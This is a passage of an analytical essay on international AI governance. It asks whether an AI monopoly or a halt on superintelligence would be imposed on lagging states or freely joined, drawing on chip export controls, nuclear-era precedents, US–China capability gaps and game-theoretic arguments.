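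Forethought also lists ways other countries could pressure the United States. They could withhold chips or chip-making machines, sell them to China instead, close their markets to American AI products, or build their own AGI programme. In an extreme case they might threaten cyber attacks or war. But Forethought wants them to use this leverage only to get a minority share in an American-led project, and it thinks the threats may not need to be very credible because the United States would give up so little. Leicht's objection is much stronger against a demand that the United States stop altogether. The Netherlands has leverage through ASML, but most laggards have nothing an AI developer needs.

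| Proposal | Could a state refuse? | Whom would the rules bind? | Who would vote? | Who could end them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | Yes, but members would deny it AI chips | Signatories | Not specified | Not specified |
| Intelsat for AGI, by Forethought | Yes, but it would lose AI trade unless it kept to the training limit | Members, and outsiders that want good standing | Members, with 52% for the United States | Two-thirds of the votes could change the treaty |
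| The halt by Scher and colleagues | It could refuse to sign, but would still face chip controls and possibly force | All parties, and in practice outsiders too | The United States and China | The United States and China together. Any party could leave if it gave up its large groups of chips |
| The draft by If Anyone Builds It | As in the halt above | As in the halt above | All parties, and fifteen states on the council | All parties together, with the same terms for leaving |
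| The middle-power plan | The superpowers could refuse, but would face growing pressure | The coalition, and in practice the superpowers | Presumably the coalition | Presumably the coalition |

### What already affects other states in 2026

The United States already denies chips to other countries without a treaty. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rules also cover many chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so TSMC has to follow them in Taiwan. Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls on chip-making equipment in 2023, after American pressure. Scher and colleagues count dozens of countries that the American controls have covered in recent years, and treat the controls as an especially relevant precedent.

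China could not refuse the American controls on chip exports, had no vote on them and cannot end them. The United States can change them at any time. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip sales to most of the world, and the Trump administration dropped them that May. In December 2025 Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved customers in China its H200, a stronger chip than it had previously been allowed to sell there. The controls also leave American companies free to train whatever they want. MAGIC, Intelsat for AGI and the two halt treaties would all restrict those companies.

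The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, places no requirements on other states. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that month that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It gives governments worried about American AI no right to inspect anything or to complain.

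Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios and Reuters reported in September 2026 that the next exchange was due by November. Scher and colleagues included secure channels between American and Chinese officials among the early steps towards their agreement, long before any limits on training. As announced, the dialogue sets no such limits and does not include other countries.

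China has also promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, open to all states. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of the emerging body, contrasts it with arrangements such as the Council of Europe's AI convention, which accept a smaller membership in order to tie AI governance to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. China says the organisation is based on equality, development and respect for sovereignty, and that it wants to widen access to AI. Every proposal for a monopoly or a halt enforced through chip controls depends on restricting that access for states that stay outside.

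## Whether an AI monopoly would be imposed on laggards or freely joined

A state that stayed outside an AI monopoly would lose access to advanced chips, and the two drafts for a halt would also let members attack a non-party's data centres. The victors of 1919, 1945 and 1991 treated defeated states in a similar way, so it is natural to expect the leaders in AI to impose a monopoly on everyone else. The argument has three premises:

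1. Deep control of a state's technology has mostly fallen on states that had lost a war.
2. The victors have kept the decisive technology of their time for themselves.
3. An AI monopoly would need deep control of every state that could build a competing system.

If all three are true, the leaders would run the monopoly and the laggards would live under its deep control. Deep control means that outsiders can ban research or production, enter any site, and stay until they decide to leave. This prediction is an inference from the cases studied by Tanner and the other historians of disarmament, who were not writing about AI.

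### How well the premises fit the cases

The occupiers of Germany had all these powers after 1945, and UNSCOM came close to having them in Iraq. States that had not lost a war accepted much less. The members of the European Coal and Steel Community let it fine their companies and share out their coal for fifty years, but they did not let it ban research. More than 140 states have accepted short-notice nuclear inspections under the Additional Protocol, and each can still leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Defeated states did give up more control than others, but the difference would probably look smaller in a list of cases that did not begin with the aftermath of wars.

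The victors' habit of keeping decisive technology is clearest in weapons. The Allies kept their armies in 1919, Congress withheld atomic data even from Britain in 1946, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty left five states with the bomb. There are exceptions, such as the Washington naval treaty and France's decision to put its coal and steel under a High Authority, but neither required a state to give up a technology in which it was far ahead. The Baruch Plan would have required this of the United States, which meant to keep its bombs until the end of the process.

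An AI leader might be even less willing to give up its lead. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on an early version of MIRI's agreement, Aaron Scher pointed out that governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies develop most AI and sell it for ordinary uses. He compared the roughly $10 billion market for the chemicals banned by the Montreal Protocol with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. Annual sales and a company's value aren't directly comparable, but the gap is still enormous.

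The premise that a monopoly needs deep control everywhere is the weakest of the three today. A state with no large groups of AI chips has nothing for inspectors to find, and denying it chips may be enough. Many states would still need inspectors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, though few of them can have had the computing power to build it.

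*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) shows that the amount of control would grow over time. Barnett, who also worked on MIRI's agreement, cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train now, a hundred times the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for MAGIC. Developers could train it within the limit after a little over four years at the slower rate, or just over one year at the faster rate. Inspectors would then have to look for much smaller groups of chips in many more countries, unless the monopoly also stopped research that reduces the computation needed for training.

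Barnett adds that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The files of the best open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. If a dangerous model escaped from the monopoly, denying others chips would no longer be enough, and the monopoly's owners would have to control small computers everywhere.

### What scholars do with the atomic comparison

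This argument relies heavily on the attempt to control atomic energy, because it is the only time the leading states seriously discussed an international monopoly of a decisive technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case.

Some of these works support the argument that leaders protect their lead. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to take the same view of any AI plan that locks in one country's advantage. In their account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt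 that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI without some shared understanding of what a stable balance would be.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager use the nuclear case to broaden the options for AI policy. They revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control, but admit that it would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent. They also discuss a more modest arrangement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which a few states would have advanced AI, accept norms on its use and share the benefits.

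Critics say AI and nuclear technology are too different. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), an article on AI and international law, describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that depend on particular materials found only in some places. Girish Sastry and colleagues think chips can take the place of those materials, because chips are physical objects made by few companies. But they concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that nothing in the nuclear field resembles a trained model that anyone can copy.

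Hatz answers that the differences are often instructive, since it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a fair defence of the research, but it gives little help in predicting what states will do. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case. It shows that a monopoly can fail when the leader's main rival refuses, but it is less informative about how weaker states would have fared, because the plan never took effect.

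### What could take the place of defeat

The main objection to the argument is that nobody has defeated or occupied the laggards. The founders of an AI monopoly would therefore need some other leverage over states that refused to join, as the United States would have needed over the Soviet Union in 1946.

Dependence on chips is the best candidate. Scher estimates that about three factories in the world make the part of advanced AI chips that does the calculating, and new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature. Poorer access to chips already handicaps Chinese companies. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Later in 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies, and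 Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases as a result (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing Reuters).

But chip denial works slowly, and it does not force a state to admit inspectors. Chips a country already owns keep running. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and that smuggled ones leave few records. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is moving its software to chips made by Huawei. So chip dependence looks like a strong means of keeping most states from building leading systems, but it seems to give little control over what they do at home.

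Sanctions have a mixed record. South Korea gave up its plutonium plant in 1976 under American pressure, but it relied on American troops. India withstood pressure for more than three decades and then got an exemption. Iraq was under an embargo for nearly thirteen years after losing a war, and most of its disarmament took place in the first year.

The newest precedent for using force is the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents the strike as evidence that this kind of enforcement already exists. The strike shows that a state will attack a programme it fears, but it is poor evidence that an attack makes the target accept control. After it was bombed in 1998, Iraq kept inspectors out for nearly four years.

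Some strategists want to rely on the threat of sabotage instead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power could wreck any project that was about to give another power dominance. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that such threats might slow development at the frontier for a while, but find it implausible that they would stop it permanently. They also fear that a country might fire missiles at a data centre to keep its threat credible, risking nuclear escalation.

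### How far behind the others are

A very large lead in AI capability might let one country impose a monopoly on others, as armies imposed terms on defeated states in 1945. Most measurements compare American models with Chinese ones, because these are the only two countries with many models near the frontier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, uses nine tests in five fields. Both express the gap as time. Estimates from Bloomberg Intelligence (reported in The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026) and Stanford University's annual AI Index (reported in Caixin Global, *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds*, 2026) compare scores instead.

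| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and the leading American models | About 8 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese models and their Western rivals, late in 2026 | Possibly up to 9 months |
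| Bloomberg Intelligence | Top Chinese and American scores, October 2026 | 3 per cent |
| Stanford AI Index | Top Chinese and American models, April 2026 | 2.7 per cent |

An open model is one whose files anyone can download and run. Most leading Chinese developers publish theirs.

The race looks closer when measured in percentages than in months, partly because good models all score well on the same tests. On LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4. DeepSeek's model earned about 3 per cent fewer points than Anthropic's but lost about 14 per cent more. Harder tasks separate the models further. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave a new Chinese open model 41 tasks in attacking browser software. It never gained full control of its target, while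 the strongest American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison is with what those models can do, not what the public can get from them.

The estimates measured in time are more useful here, and even the largest is little more than a year. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, from 1945 to 1949, and could not make the Soviet Union accept inspectors. A lead of seven or eight months would not give a state the power over its rivals that defeating them would, unless the lead grew. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how a leading state could reassure others, describes how a small lead could compound if better AI speeds up work on the next generation. Some writers go further and expect the first state with very powerful AI to get its way on everything and to keep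 that position indefinitely. Nobody has seen a lead jump like this, and in Epoch AI's figures since 2023 the gap has stayed within fourteen months.

These figures cover only the strongest laggard. Brazil or Poland can download a model about four months behind the leaders, but they could not train it themselves. They are close behind in using AI but very far behind in developing it, and a monopoly would control development. How a laggard would be treated therefore probably depends on whether it has nuclear weapons, needs foreign chips for an AI industry of its own, or has hardly any such industry.

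### Nuclear-armed rivals

China is the only nuclear-armed rival of the United States with models near the frontier. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended in 2024 that the United States build up a lead and use it to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan depends on China letting the United States reach superintelligence without going to war first. The United States would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses.

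They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. Either might do so if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very fast, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Such a crisis could end in war or a hurried bargain, but it would be very unlikely to end with foreign inspectors running Chinese laboratories against China's will.

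If China joins at all, it will therefore probably be through a bargain. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe one that might appeal to both sides. The United States and China would agree now that whichever of them wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that a state would value a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources more than a 20 per cent chance of having all of it.

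This follows if each additional share of power is worth less than the one before. Suppose a state values a share *x* at the square root of *x*, so that holding all the power is worth 1 and holding none is worth 0.

| Chance of winning | Value of racing | Value of a guaranteed share of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Both rivals gain from the deal, but a state with no chance of winning (the last row) has nothing to trade, so this reasoning gives the two leaders no motive to include it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that the offer expires, because a state that already has superintelligence no longer needs to share. The deal also depends on the winner keeping its promise when nobody could force it to. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers partial remedies, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules an AI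 system follows.

American politics may delay such a bargain for a long time. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer, and Qian infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". No lead would be large enough for a government that thinks this way to offer China equal terms.

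China could no longer deter an attack if AI could find its submarines and mobile missile launchers or stop every incoming missile. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks countermeasures would prevent this, even against a superintelligence. Russia and Pakistan could also deter an attack on a data centre, but their weapons would not get them any chips, so they are more likely to be excluded than inspected.

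### Middle powers that need other countries' chips

Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Canada have AI researchers and money, but they rely on chips designed in the United States and made mostly in Taiwan. They would probably join under pressure, as West Germany and South Korea did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Japan and the Netherlands similarly adopted export controls on chip-making equipment in 2023 after the United States asked them to. Their parliaments would vote on joining, as Finland's did in 1947, and some members would be sincerely glad to join.

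Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. It would offer them security and access to AI computing for permitted uses, and could impose economic sanctions on those that still refused. Scher and colleagues want the agreement, but their forecast is plausible as long as both superpowers take part, because a state that refused would have no other supplier of AI computing.

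If the United States led a monopoly without China, a middle power could get its AI from China instead. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, finds that Chinese companies publish models close to the frontier despite a shortage of chips and charge much less than their competitors. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models when the paper appeared. But models are easier to export than chips, and it is uncertain whether Huawei could make enough chips for both China and other countries.

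The few middle powers that control part of the chip industry would get better terms, as they do in Forethought's plan. France and Britain have nuclear weapons but belong with this group because they are American allies and no one is threatening to attack them.

### States with little AI industry

Most countries could lose access to chips without their consent, because the monopoly would not depend on them for anything. They might still sign, since they would give up little by promising not to build what they cannot build, and most early members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty signed for the same reason. But they would have no part in the main decisions. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that relying on a club of technologically advanced states risks deepening the division between rich and poor countries, a complaint that critics also make about the nuclear regime.

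Two developments would bring these states more attention, some of it unwelcome. One is cheaper training, which would make small groups of chips worth inspecting. The other is the movement of chips and people. Barnett notes that researchers could escape a ban by moving to states that are hard to monitor. The American rules on rented chips show how this attention can spread, because they reach data centres across Asia in countries that may have no leading AI company.

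Sharing the benefits of AI could also change the laggards' position. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, members would regulate the most advanced AI at home, spread its benefits widely, and together restrict exports to states that did not take part. Poor countries would therefore gain from joining, but they could lose access to those exports if they refused.

### The case for joining freely

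The best reason to expect states to join freely is that they fear a shared catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their book's website that no government that understood the danger would want to build superintelligence, because it would kill its builder along with everyone else. Scher likewise contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over its enemies.

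Much depends on how large governments think the risk is. Suppose a ruler values dominance at 1, life under the treaty at *s*, and the death of everyone at 0, and expects superintelligence to kill everyone with probability *r*. The ruler then does better by breaking the treaty whenever 1 − *r* is greater than *s*. If life under the treaty is worth half as much as dominance, the ruler will break it at any risk below 50 per cent. A ruler who considers extinction far worse than merely losing everything would be more careful, as would one who expected punishment. But a moderate risk may still not deter an ambitious government.

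Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a state might be reckless enough to proceed if it believed the danger was about 5 per cent, but they argue that the real danger is far higher. Many researchers disagree. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more, which means that most put it lower. If governments believe the typical researcher, fear alone will not persuade every state to join. Yudkowsky and Soares would then rely on the allied powers' readiness to use force, which would mean imposing the monopoly on any state that refused.

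*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study of rival superpowers, concludes that a moratorium on superintelligence is not necessarily against a state's own interest. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had illustrated the opposite view with Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment, in September 2025, a few weeks before campaigners called for a ban. The study models only superpowers, so it cannot show what a laggard would do.

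Access to benefits is a weaker reason for consent than it appears, because much of what the monopoly offered would be something its founders had first taken away. Outsiders can buy many chips today, for example, but under the monopoly only members would get them. Gruber calls the ability to remove others' options in this way go-it-alone power. Medical discoveries from a joint laboratory would be a real gain, because laggards do not have them now.

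Equal rules would make consent more believable, as they did for West Germany in 1951. A universal ban on the most advanced AI would take the most from the United States and China and almost nothing from a country that could not build it. It would also free that country from the fear that one of the two would dominate it. Laggards should therefore find a ban much easier to join than a monopoly, in which they would give up any prospect of catching up and still have to trust the owners. A ban governed only by Washington and Beijing would lose part of this advantage.

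### Whether laggards could hold the leaders back

Some laggards might have enough power to impose terms on the leader. If Taiwan and the Netherlands acted together, they could in principle demand limits on American companies in exchange for continued deliveries of chips and chip-making machines.

So far the United States has put pressure on the suppliers, and Taiwan depends on it for protection against China. Leicht thinks no American government would let foreigners dictate its AI policy, which seems right if they demanded that it stop completely. The suppliers could more realistically win better terms, as the states without nuclear weapons did in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

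Laggards could also hold the leaders back by not cooperating. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or threats could deal with a few states that refused to let others track their chips. But if those states together held enough chips, the leaders would no longer trust the system. Governments might also keep inspectors out of military data centres, and each one that did would give the others an excuse to do the same. Laggards' power to spoil an agreement is probably greater than their power to shape one, but it shrinks if the leaders act before chips spread further.

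### Why there may be no monopoly

The argument about imposition depends on the leaders wanting a monopoly, and at present they do not. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. The Trump administration says it seeks "global AI dominance", and in September 2026, while Amodei and others were asking for a slower pace, Trump repeated that the United States was leading China and would continue to. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not appear to be racing for superintelligence, at least in public, but may feel forced to start if Americans keep saying there is a race.

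They also think that plans for an international AI monopoly face some of the obstacles that defeated international control of atomic energy. They expect more from joint research on safety, since no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A state could share safety methods in the same way without asking other states to accept inspectors.

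Several of the works that Hatz reviewed predict a patchwork of overlapping institutions rather than a monopoly or a single agency. Some institutions would set safety standards, while others would share research or restrict particular military uses. This arrangement would demand much less of laggards than a monopoly would, but it would also do little to restrain the leading companies.

The chance to build a monopoly may be passing. Barnett lists the spread of chips, cheaper training and the release of dangerous models among the changes that could make control infeasible, and he considers the last two almost impossible to reverse. If he is right, a government that became convinced of the danger only after such changes would need far more intrusive powers than one that acted now, and would be less likely to get them by consent.
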